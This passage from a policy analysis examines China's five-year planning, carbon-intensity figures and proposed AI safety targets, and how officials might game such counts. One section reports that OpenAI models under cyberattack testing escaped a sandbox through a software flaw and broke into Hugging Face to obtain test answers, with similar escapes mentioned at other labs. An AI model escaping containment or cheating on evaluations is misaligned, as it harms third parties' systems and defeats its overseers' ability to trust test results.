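Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate that, given reported economic growth, a 12.4% cut in intensity means emissions rose by 13% in five years, while a 17.7% cut means they rose by only 6%. They conclude that the new definition can't explain the whole revision.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that in 2020 there were 15 units of process emissions for every 100 units of energy emissions. If energy emissions then rose to 113 and the total rose by 6%, from 115 to about 122, process emissions must have fallen to about 9, a drop of about 40% in five years. A construction slump could explain part of that drop, but the rest would have to come from other changes to the data. The government could have avoided doubts about those changes by publishing both series side by side.

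Still, the new figure also misses the target, by only 0.3 points. Officials choosing a number purely to declare success would probably have chosen 18%.

### What the new measure does to the 2030 goal

The 15th plan asks for a 17% cut in carbon intensity, which looks only slightly easier than the last target. How much emissions may rise depends on growth. If the economy grows by a share g each year, emissions in 2030 can be

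0.83 × (1 + g)⁵

times their 2025 level. With growth of 4.5% a year this is 1.03, and with 5% it is 1.06. The target therefore leaves room for emissions to rise by 3% to 6%, as Myllyvirta and Schäpe point out. On the old data, they say, China would have needed a 2% fall.

The old data would have required more because China has also promised to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% between 2005 and 2030. The government put the cut by 2020 at 48.4%, which left intensity at 51.6% of its 2005 level. The two versions of 2021-2025 then lead to different places:

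| | Reported 17.7% cut | Earlier figures, 12.4% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 2025 (2005 = 100) | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Level in 2030 after a further 17% cut | 35.2 | 37.5 |
| Total cut since 2005 | 64.8% | 62.5% |
| Cut needed in 2026-2030 to reach 65% | about 18% | about 23% |

A 17% target brings China almost exactly to its pledge under the revised figure but leaves it clearly short under the earlier ones. The comparison is approximate because the government may also revise its figures for the years before 2020. Li Shuo of the US-based Asia Society called the new target a "quiet recalibration" that shows how difficult the 2030 goal had become.

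The plan also has no limit on total national emissions, although the previous one had introduced the idea and the April 2026 carbon measures assess provinces on their totals. Its wording on coal is softer too. In 2021 Xi said China would gradually reduce coal consumption during the 15th plan, but the plan promises only to promote a peak. A change of leader can't explain this, since Xi was in charge both times. Worries about energy security are a more likely reason, and they affect a long-serving leader as much as a new one.

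Patel notes that regulators also changed the method for calculating energy intensity in 2023, leaving out non-fossil energy and fuel that factories use as a raw material, such as coal made into plastic. This can make the measured fall in intensity much larger. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 16 of them non-fossil, and five years later uses 120, 26 of them non-fossil, while its economy grows by 28%. On the old measure, energy intensity falls by about 6%, because 120/128 is 0.94. On the new one, if no fuel is used as a raw material, the energy counted rises from 84 to 94 units and intensity falls by almost 13%.

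Leaving out wind and solar power made sense, as it had for the limit on total energy use. But it also brings within reach a 13.5% target that is very hard to meet when they are counted. A local official who produced the same improvement by changing the figures would risk punishment. The centre can produce it by changing the method, but it does so openly, at least if outsiders can see the old and new methods together.

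### The National Development Planning Law

On 12 March 2026, the day it approved the 15th plan, the National People's Congress passed a law on how China makes and carries out its five-year plans. Continuity was one of the stated aims. In his explanation of the draft to the congress, Li Hongzhong, a vice-chair of its Standing Committee, spoke of following one blueprint to the end, with each group of leaders continuing the work of the last. Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the legislature's constitution and law committee, said the law should keep long-term priorities from changing easily with the economic cycle or with personnel, according to China Policy's *National Development Planning Law*.

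The law puts the existing way of drafting and approving plans into legal form. Hubei Daily (2026) printed all 38 articles. The rules on amendment and evaluation work as follows:

- Nobody may adjust a published plan outside the legal procedure. If an evaluation shows that it needs changing, the State Council proposes an amendment, the Party centre agrees to it, and the Standing Committee of the congress approves it (Articles 20 and 21).
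- Halfway through the plan, the State Council organises an evaluation. Once the Party centre agrees, it goes to the Standing Committee, and the State Council must reply in writing to the committee's comments (Article 30).
- Before the plan ends, the State Council evaluates it again and sends the results to the congress along with the next draft plan (Article 31).

The final evaluation could help priorities carry over from one plan to the next, because deputies will have the record of the last plan when they consider the next one. Annual plans must also break down the main indicators into yearly targets. This makes it harder to ignore a five-year goal until its last year, though it could bring back some of the year-end rushes that the 2022 change was meant to ease.

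The amendment rules should restrain provinces and ministries more than they restrain the centre. China Policy's *Two Sessions* describes the law as a way to take back discretion that local governments and ministries had used to alter plans when leaders changed. Provincial governments must now submit their draft plans to the national planners, who check that they fit the national plan. But the studies collected in *Central–Local Relations* found that such centralisation had not always improved environmental policy.

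The centre largely evaluates itself. The NDRC helps draft the plan, monitors it and carries out both evaluations with other departments. The Party centre sees the evaluations before the legislature does. The legislature's deputies can then ask questions, but they have rarely opposed a plan. They approved the 15th plan by 2,758 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the congress.

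Some deputies wanted more detailed rules on amendment, evaluation and oversight. The committee in charge of the bill replied that other laws already covered some of these points and that officials could work out others in practice, but it agreed to strengthen public supervision. Article 30 requires the State Council's mid-term evaluation, the legislators' comments and the government's reply to be published "in an appropriate manner", which lets the government decide how much detail to give. Trivium China's *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026) is less hopeful, judging by its title.

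The law has no penalty for missing a target, and it doesn't mention the difference between binding and anticipatory ones. Results become an "important reference" for judging regions and departments, and officials can face legal liability for abusing their power or neglecting their duties. China Policy notes that the standards for punishing unauthorised changes are still too vague to have much force.

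The articles also don't specify how statisticians must calculate an indicator. To lower the 17% carbon target to 15%, the State Council would need the agreement of the Party centre and a vote of the Standing Committee. The law doesn't clearly require either step if the State Council keeps the target at 17% but adds another shrinking industry to the measure. Requiring every evaluation to report results using the method in place when the target was set would close much of this gap.

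### The campaign on officials' performance

The Party also tried to change officials' attitudes in the same months. In February 2026 it began a campaign to teach the "correct view of political performance", aimed mainly at leaders from county level up. In the official notice, it told them to look for and correct problems in their own work, and to revise rules that encouraged the wrong behaviour. The campaign was to finish by the end of July.

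The timing was deliberate, because provinces, cities, counties and townships were all due to change their leaders in turn, starting in the plan's first year. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in a review for the state news agency that Xi said in January that this turnover made the subject especially relevant. A leader could help write a local plan in the spring and hand it to a successor before the results of its first year were known.

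The Party wanted less spending on projects that look impressive and leave debts behind. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* describes a case that the Party journal Qiushi republished as a warning. A county with a yearly revenue of 300 to 400 million yuan borrowed more than 700 million to build an industrial park, which then made heavy losses. The journal's positive example was the cleanup of a polluted stream in Chongqing. A study guide from Shanghai Jiao Tong University quotes Xi saying that government needs stability and continuity, and criticising new officials who refuse to deal with what their predecessors left behind.

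The Party put considerable effort into the campaign. Yang and colleagues count 12 central guidance groups, covering 30 places and organisations, and 2,084 supervision teams at lower levels. In June the campaign's office and the Party's discipline commission publicly named failings in Nanning, Jiuquan and the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou, according to a digest from Beijing Normal University. Mayors probably worry more about public criticism from the commission than about study sessions.

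On 24 August the Party's leading group said the campaign had basically ended and corrected prominent problems. Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) gives no figures to support this, such as projects cancelled or debts avoided. Xi called the work a long-term task and asked for better "differentiated" assessment, which would presumably judge a poor mountain county by different standards from a rich port.

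One risk is that officials treat the campaign as another thing to document. Shi Chenghu (2026), a scholar at the Party school in Nanjing, argues that formalism, the habit of satisfying superiors with the appearance of work, has become an unwritten institution in local government and distorts how officials apply the correct view of performance. Another risk is that officials "lie flat", doing as little as possible. The economist Zhou Li'an, whom China Policy profiles, says officials used to compete on growth but now compete on many goals, and an environmental or safety failure can cancel out everything else they achieve. Some respond by trying to excel at every goal, and others by lying flat.

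The 2026 study guide contains almost the same slogan that Guangdong's Party committee used in 2011, when it reminded local leaders that success did not have to come during their own tenure. Central rules from 2006 had already told leaders to serve their full five years except in special cases, but when Eaton and Kostka examined the data several years later, officials were leaving their posts sooner than before.

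## What China's plans require on AI development and AI safety

The 15th five-year plan mentions AI 30 times, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), but none of the plan's 20 main indicators concerns AI safety. The closest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which planners expect to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. That indicator is anticipatory, and it measures growth. Provincial leaders therefore have no national numerical target for AI safety to meet. But officials at several levels have numerical goals for spreading AI, and one large city has put two binding AI safety targets in its own plan.

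### What the plan asks for

The drafters promise to strengthen three existing tools, which EUCLERA translates as algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, a company whose AI service can influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

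The plan also provides for managing risk over an AI system's whole life, through security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It doesn't specify which agency would do the monitoring, what would trigger a warning, or when any of this must be working. According to the newsletter, the wording closely follows Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025, so it has support from the top leadership. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for an AI emergency mechanism across several departments, with regular drills, which suggests that officials had not yet built one.

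The plan's section on AI regulation tells the authorities to crack down on three problems: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The newsletter says these cover only a narrow range of the risks. At the same political meetings, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control, which the plan doesn't mention. The newsletter also considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That seems fair, since a list of AI risks written in March 2021, when the legislature approved the previous plan, would have come well before ChatGPT.

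The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security, as the translator explains in a note to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The drafters also use it for using AI to protect the state and the public. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a promise in the draft to "deepen the application of AI in security governance". A local official could therefore pursue AI *anquan* by buying better surveillance software rather than by making AI systems safer.

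Some of the research the plan supports could help with safety in the narrower sense. The plan calls for more work on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, and for a system for evaluating what models can do.

They also call for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The newsletter says the term "general AI" had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. In its interpretation, the phrase is cautious because "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in one method, and because the Chinese term does not always carry the connotations of the English "AGI". The phrase appears in a passage on improving algorithms. The risk-management provisions come two chapters later and don't mention general AI.

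It is unclear who would answer for the safety tasks. In the closing chapter, the drafters promise to assign responsibility for binding indicators and "security safeguards", but not for industrial tasks. AI regulation could count as either a security safeguard or an industrial task, because it concerns security but appears in the part of the plan on digital development rather than the part on national security. The drafters call for joint Party and government accountability for workplace safety and farmland, but not for AI.

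### Goals of 70% and 90%

The State Council gave much more definite instructions on adoption in August 2025, in a document on deepening the AI Plus initiative, which aims to bring AI into industry, consumption, public services and government. The goal is for the penetration rate of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET. Smart terminals include phones and computers with built-in AI, and agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

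The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration. The rate could be a share of people, devices or firms. If 90% of a city's residents own an AI phone but only 10% of its firms use an agent, officials could report either number, and they will probably prefer the higher one.

The goals have moved down the levels of government in the usual way. Baotou municipal government's *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026) cites both the State Council's document and that of the city's region, Inner Mongolia. Dongguan municipal government's *东莞市加快建设“人工智能+”城市实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026) copies the 90% goal for the southern manufacturing city and adds goals for firms, showcase projects and output. In July 2026 one district of Beijing circulated a draft five-year plan for its AI industry.

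Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, set a faster schedule than the central government's. Under its AI Plus action plan of December 2025, the city aims to pass 70% a year before the national deadline and 80% by 2027. Provinces and cities have long set more ambitious growth targets than the central government's, too.

| Government | Date of document | Main numerical goals |
|---|---|---|
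| State Council | August 2025 | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| Chongqing | December 2025 | Adoption above 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027 |
| Dongguan | July 2026 | At least 800 firms, 300 showcase uses and over 100 billion yuan of output by 2028; adoption above 90% and output above 150 billion by 2030 |
| Chongqing | July 2026 | Adoption of 90%, 1,000 AI firms and a core industry of 250 billion yuan by 2030 |

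Shandong wants AI revenue above 250 billion yuan by 2028 and more than 10% of the national total, according to a Huanqiu report on the province's plan. Whether it reaches the 10% target also depends on other provinces' revenue, and at most nine provinces could exceed that share at the same time.

There also seems to be no settled definition of the AI industry. If 250 billion yuan is a tenth of the national total, the total in 2028 is 2.5 trillion. But in March 2026 the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The industry would have to more than quadruple in two years for both figures to be right, so they probably cover different things.

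### AI in official assessments

Some local governments assign AI tasks in the format of the target responsibility system. The AI Plus task list of Nanyang, a city in Henan, sets a deadline for each task and names the departments that must carry it out. For example, the planning and data offices have until the end of 2027 to set up a computing centre. In Chongqing, the executive vice-mayor leads coordination of AI Plus, and the action plan names the departments responsible for each task.

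Chongqing has also begun counting AI spending from state-owned firms' research budgets as profit when it assesses the firms' managers. If a firm earns 100 million yuan after spending 20 million on AI research, its managers get credit for 120 million. They can therefore invest in AI without lowering the profit they are judged on.

This is clear evidence that AI is now part of one kind of official assessment, but that assessment covers company managers. Neither Chongqing document says that the adoption rate counts in evaluating the city's own leaders, although the city cut parts of the December plan before publishing it. Even without such a rule, officials may compete on AI if they believe their superiors are watching.

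Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) collects the results that local governments advertised at political meetings early that year. Zhejiang reported about 680 billion yuan in revenue from its core AI industry, up by more than 20%. Guangdong said it had the most specialised small AI firms of any province, and Beijing said it had the most registered large models. Registration exists so that regulators can check AI services, but here the number of registered models is treated as a measure of industrial success, which gives a city that is proud of its number a reason to want registration to be quick.

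The central leadership has warned against too much of this competition. *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership* (Li, 2025) reports that Xi questioned in July 2025 whether every province should rush into AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In August, NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach (Fortune, 2025). In November, Vice-Premier He Lifeng warned provinces about duplicated high-tech projects.

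But the central government kept subsidising the use of AI. The South China Morning Post noted that the NDRC would keep issuing vouchers to help companies pay for computing power. The plans from Baotou, Dongguan and the Beijing district all came after these warnings, and People's Daily (2026) repeated Zhang's warning. The warnings were about wasted investment, so a province could follow them closely without doing anything about safety.

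### Chongqing's binding targets

On 31 July 2026 Chongqing issued its AI plan for the next five years, Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). It has 13 indicators, and the 11 that measure growth, adoption and events are anticipatory. The two on safety are binding:

- Illegal information may make up at most 5% of training data.
- At least 90% of the content that models generate must pass inspection.

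At least one Chinese municipality already has binding AI safety targets. Its planners divided their indicators much as national planners did in 2006.

The targets are not demanding, however, because the same two thresholds already appear in technical requirements that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. Under those requirements, AI companies must not collect data from a source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, and at least 90% of sampled answers must pass. A city whose companies already follow the requirements has little more to do to meet the targets. The planners also left the column for 2025 results blank for both indicators, so readers can't tell how far the city is from either target.

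They don't explain how to combine results from different models either. If nine models pass 95% of the time and a tenth passes 45% of the time, the average is 90%, so the city would meet its target even though one model fails more than half its tests. A note under the table adds to the doubt by describing all the indicators, including the binding ones, as guidance and policy reference.

Both targets are about content, so neither figure would get worse if an AI agent mistakenly deleted a hospital's records but wrote only polite, lawful text. To address such dangers, the plan calls for research on interpretability and on aligning models with human values, limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, and a "circuit breaker" with one-button control, but it sets no number or deadline for any of these. It also supports work on agents that can learn and evolve by themselves.

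The planners seem to have set targets for what inspectors could already count, as Naughton thinks their predecessors did with energy intensity. Central agencies are trying to expand what can be measured. In 2026 the market regulator and the NDRC issued guidance on measuring AI, which, according to a Huanqiu report, addresses the problem that AI cannot yet be measured accurately. The two agencies want technical standards for reliable, safe and trustworthy AI, and methods for monitoring a system's internal state.

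### The Safety Governance Framework and the Cybersecurity Law

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, a year after the first. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes its three classes of risk. The first is inherent in the technology, such as false answers. The second comes from how the technology is used, and includes deepfakes and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The third covers wider effects on society, such as energy use and the possibility that AI becomes self-aware.

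The framework also lists more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy models should check third-party tools for weaknesses. Operators should keep logs and watermark what their systems produce. The technical safeguards include kill switches.

The framework is a technical document of the standards committee, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Experts from companies, research institutes and the national computer emergency centre wrote it under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs describes the first version as a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. The committee's documents can still affect companies, because its 2024 requirements guide the security assessments that AI services need for registration. But the framework assigns no tasks to mayors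 or governors.

The Cybersecurity Law has full legal force, though its AI provisions are vague. The legislature amended it in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article sets no deadline, measure of success or penalty. AI companies must meet the law's general security duties because they run networks. The amendment raised the maximum fine for breaches with exceptionally serious consequences to 10 million yuan.

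### Leaders who answer for cyber incidents

Party leaders already answer personally for some cybersecurity failures. In 2017 the Party's central office issued measures that make every Party committee responsible for cybersecurity in its area or organisation. The committee's top leader has primary responsibility, and the member in charge of cybersecurity is directly responsible.

The measures list incidents for which superiors must trace responsibility upwards, if necessary to the top leader. These include large leaks of personal data and leaks of state secrets. If officials fail to respond in time, the list also covers attacks on critical infrastructure that disrupt many people's lives or cause heavy losses, and attacks that take the website of a city government or higher authority offline for more than six hours. Concealing an incident is a separate ground for punishment. Party committees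 must also hold regular assessments and send the results to the department that manages officials' careers.

Unlike a death ceiling, the measures set no yearly limit on incidents, so they should not cause bunching or a ratchet effect. But leaders still have a reason to hide incidents, and those who invest heavily in prevention get little credit if nothing happens.

The 2017 measures contain nothing specific to AI. They would cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital database and exposed a million patients' records, since a large leak counts whatever caused it. They would probably not cover a model that gave someone instructions for making a toxin, or one that deceived its developers during testing, unless one of the listed incidents followed.

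The reporting rules have the same limit. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. An AI failure that damages a network or exposes data can fall under these rules. But they don't require a company to report a dangerous ability it discovers in a model before anyone misuses it, because no network incident has occurred.

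### Legislation in the second half of 2026

Chinese lawmakers continue to address AI one sector at a time. In August they reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defended this approach in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026). They argue that risks differ too much between industries for a single law to be precise, and that a comprehensive law should follow when conditions allow. They would also move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment from administrative regulations into higher-level law to make them easier to enforce. In September, the Party newspaper Guangming Daily published an article by Professor Zou Zugeng on protecting AI's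 development through cybersecurity law. Cowhig (2026) introduces it in English in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*.

In March the newsletter on the plan predicted that no comprehensive AI law was imminent, and so far it has been right. On 6 November the legislature's Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those the committee adopted.

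At the same session the committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. In March Li had especially emphasized safety and said that AI must "remain under the control of people". His successor will inherit the adoption goals for 2027 and 2030 but no national numerical target for safety.

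## Whether binding AI safety targets would work

The mid-term evaluation of the 15th five-year plan, probably in 2028, will be the first regular opportunity to give provincial leaders a national target for AI safety. Planners would have to choose something to count, and officials have already gamed counts of energy, pollution and deaths.

### Four possible targets

The planners could consider at least four:

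- a yearly cap on serious AI incidents in each province
- a minimum share of frontier models (the most capable ones) that must go through a safety evaluation before release
- a minimum share of AI research money for safety
- deadlines for fixing known faults in AI systems.

The research share has the clearest supporters. In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met near Oxford and issued a joint statement (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

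The next month, Zhang proposed 10% of capital and Lee Kai-Fu, who had just founded an AI company, proposed a fifth of researchers, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). These figures may be closer than they look, because they are shares of different things. If a company spends 10 billion yuan on AI, including 3 billion on research and development, a third of the research budget and a tenth of total AI spending both come to 1 billion.

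The scientists also wanted frontier developers to undergo independent audits and to convince regulators, before deployment, that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. That amounts to evaluating every frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reports that US congressman Greg Casar called in July 2026 for regular independent testing and compulsory disclosure of security incidents. Neither proposal sets a percentage for a governor to reach, so that version of the evaluation target is only an illustration.

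The incident cap and the repair deadlines are also illustrations. The cap is copied from China's death ceilings, whereas the scientists asked governments to track AI incidents but did not ask for a limit on their number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, one of three American state laws on frontier AI, contains neither a cap nor a repair deadline.

### Five questions

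Officials' responses to earlier targets suggest five questions to ask about each of these.

| | Cap on incidents | Share of models evaluated | Share of research money | Repair deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measure track the danger? | Poorly, if disasters are rare | Only as well as the tests do | Indirectly | Only for faults that someone has found |
| Who measures it? | The developer, sometimes the victim | The developer or a tester | Company accountants | The developer, but outsiders can retest |
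| Can the official affect it? | Only where developers or users are | Yes, if releases need approval | Yes for state money, less for private | Yes, if a repair exists |
| Can officials meet it cheaply at a deadline? | Yes, by narrowing the definition | Yes, with easy tests | Yes, by relabelling | Yes, by closing minor faults |
| Does it pay to hide failure? | Very much | Yes, if a bad result delays release | Hardly at all | Yes, because a hidden fault has no deadline |

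Most governors could do little about frontier models. In early 2024, Sixth Tone reported that Beijing alone was home to almost half of China's large language models. A target of evaluating 90% of models would be meaningless in a province without a developer. The planners could assign the target only to places with developers, but a company might then register its next model in a province without the target.

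Open models make it harder to decide which province an incident belongs to. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or modify the models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was the country's first authoritative discussion of the risks of such models, including defects that spread to systems others build on them. If a model from Hangzhou fails in a hospital in Chengdu, each province can argue that the incident belongs in the other's total.

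### What five clean years prove

Suppose two provinces both host AI developers. In one, the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and in the other it is 2%. If each year is independent of the last, their chances of getting through a five-year plan without a disaster are

0.99⁵ ≈ 95% and 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%.

Both leaders will probably finish with a perfect record, even though one ran twice the risk of the other. Suppose an assessor knows that a province's yearly risk is either 1% or 2% and at first thinks both equally likely. After five clean years, the probability that the risk is 1% rises only from 50% to about 51% (0.951 divided by 0.951 + 0.904). A 2% risk would start to look implausible only after 149 clean years, when the chance of such a run at that risk falls below 5%.

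Pooling the provinces' records helps a little. China's 31 provincial-level governments together accumulate 155 years of experience in one five-year plan, from which Beijing could learn something about the average risk. But Beijing still couldn't tell which governor deserves promotion. The provinces may also use the same few AI models, so one fault could cause disasters in many provinces at once.

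The cap also gives a leader little reason to reduce the risk. If he halves it from 2% to 1% a year, his chance of a clean five-year record improves by less than 5 percentage points. Over 3.8 years, the average tenure of city Party secretaries in Eaton and Kostka's data, it improves by 3.6 points. He would have to weigh that gain against the cost of prevention and any delay to his adoption goals.

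Near misses are more informative than disasters because they are more common. Suppose that for every disaster there are 100 near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage. The safer province would then average five near misses in five years, and the other province ten. The riskier province would have five or fewer only about 7% of the time, so a low count would be fairly good evidence of safety.

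Counting near misses works only if officials report them. If the leaders of the riskier province disclose only half of its near misses, they will report about five, the same number as honest leaders of the safer province would. A cap on near misses would give them a strong reason to underreport. The emergency drills that Miao Wei proposed in March 2026 would provide some evidence about preparedness before a disaster happens, if officials don't know the date or scenario in advance.

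### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how an official count can miss a serious event even when nobody hides it. OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could attack computer systems. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models got online through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test.

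Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, and described tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. During those days, OpenAI would have reported zero incidents even if it had counted honestly.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for compulsory reporting. California's official count of incidents would therefore have stayed at zero. Other cases had received less attention. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the attack, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed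 similar escapes days after OpenAI did.

The break-in also points to a problem with the second candidate target, testing before release. It happened while OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models, which is what such a target would encourage. An official who counted completed evaluations would have recorded progress. So a target of this kind needs rules on how to run dangerous tests safely, as well as on how many to run.

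The test score would also have been unreliable, because a model with stolen answers gets a high mark whatever it can do. In this case the theft showed more hacking ability than the score could have, but only because someone noticed it. If a model cheated in the same way on a test of whether it gives safe medical advice, a high mark would be false reassurance.

### Easy evaluations

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer called the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature, in China and elsewhere, and judged that China's evaluation of frontier risks was behind America's. The framework's drafters want to set up a national system for assessing AI safety. Sheehan and Singer think China hopes technical standards and evaluations will limit risk without burdensome regulation. An evaluation target would suit that approach, but it would put pressure on tests that are still unreliable.

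A binding target for the share of models evaluated gives developers more reason to favor tests that are quick and easy to pass. They could choose tests whose questions resemble their training data, or leave out the questions their models fail. Local officials with goals for AI adoption would have little reason to object. Planners may prefer easy tests too, as Chongqing's binding target for generated content suggests, since it uses a pass rate that companies already have to meet.

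Even with good tests, a percentage target can leave the most capable models unevaluated. A city with 20 new models can reach 90% by evaluating any 18 of them. Requiring an evaluation of every model above some level of ability would make more sense, but regulators would then have to measure ability before they knew which models to evaluate.

### Money for safety, and what counts as safety

A target for research spending avoids one of the worst problems with the cap. The share of its spending that a company devotes to safety doesn't fall when it reports an accident, so the target gives managers and local officials no new reason to hide one. The money could also pay for work that nobody would do otherwise. Fu Jie, an AI safety researcher in Hong Kong, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he had not found enough funding, and that the work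 did not guarantee career rewards.

Accountants would have to decide what to count, though. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, a company could include much of what it already does. Suppose its research budget is 3 billion yuan, and it now spends:

- 100 million on keeping advanced AI under human control
- 250 million on protecting its systems from hackers
- 300 million on filtering forbidden content
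- 350 million on making its agents follow instructions more reliably.

That is 1 billion yuan, exactly the third that the scientists proposed, and the company has not changed anything.

Some of this relabelling would be defensible. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that security research can be a building block for dealing with the risks of more advanced AI. An agent that follows instructions better is often both safer and more profitable. Two honest accountants could therefore give different totals for the same company. A narrower definition that covered only the first item would leave less room for relabelling but would also exclude useful work.

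If the target is a percentage of research spending, a company can meet it by cutting other research instead of spending more on safety. It could also move its other research to an affiliate the target doesn't cover, much as companies moved production when the Top-1000 programme limited energy use. Planners could avoid this by setting an amount of money to be spent on safety instead of a percentage. They control state research grants directly, so they could begin with those and publish a list of the projects they paid for.

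### Deadlines for repairs

Unlike the other candidates, repair deadlines have results that an outsider can check. If a developer says it has stopped a model from revealing passwords, a tester can ask the model for passwords in many new ways. The official in charge would also have a definite task to do before the deadline.

But counting repairs gives trivial and serious faults equal weight. A company that fixes 19 trivial faults and leaves one serious one has repaired 95% of them. It can also count a fault as repaired after blocking only the exact request that exposed it, even if the model still responds to slightly different wording. Giving serious faults more weight would help, but someone would have to grade them, and a developer short of time would argue for a low grade.

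Some faults have no known repair. A programmer can correct a mistake in ordinary code, but there may be no known way to ensure that a model never deceives its users. Fu said in 2024 that despite greater awareness, researchers still did not know how to solve these safety problems. A fixed deadline for repairing such a fault could lead a company to claim it had done so when it had not. It would be better to require the company to withdraw the model or limit its use until a repair passes an outside test.

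The larger problem is that a repair deadline is counted from when someone records the fault. A company therefore gives itself more deadlines the harder it searches for faults, and it can keep a perfect record by not searching. Repair deadlines make sense only if outsiders do much of the searching.

### What a target could add

The case for a binding safety target is strongest if adoption would otherwise be the only measured goal. Officials could then show progress towards the 90% adoption goal but would have little to show for time spent on safety. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that they will neglect the unmeasured task even if their superiors value it.

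A numerical safety target in the plan would also help people who already want to work on safety. A department responsible for evaluating 100 models would have a stronger case when it asks the finance office for testers and computers. At the time of Sixth Tone's report, Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, had found no major state investment in AI safety research. When an official leaves, the successor would inherit the safety target along with the adoption targets.

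A target might even help better measures develop faster. Having to judge provinces on sulphur dioxide probably gave Beijing a reason to take over emissions reporting. But instruments for measuring sulphur dioxide already existed, and nobody has an equivalent for the safety of an AI model.

The planners could get part of the benefit of a safety target without setting one if they gave adoption less weight. Or they could count an AI agent towards the adoption rate only after it had passed a safety test. Mayors would then want companies to finish their tests, but would also want the tests to be easy.

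### Measures that expire

A target in a five-year plan may have to stay in force after its measure has stopped being useful. The American state laws, for example, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure meant to identify the most capable ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already pointed out that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that better algorithms would gradually reduce the amount needed to reach a given ability.

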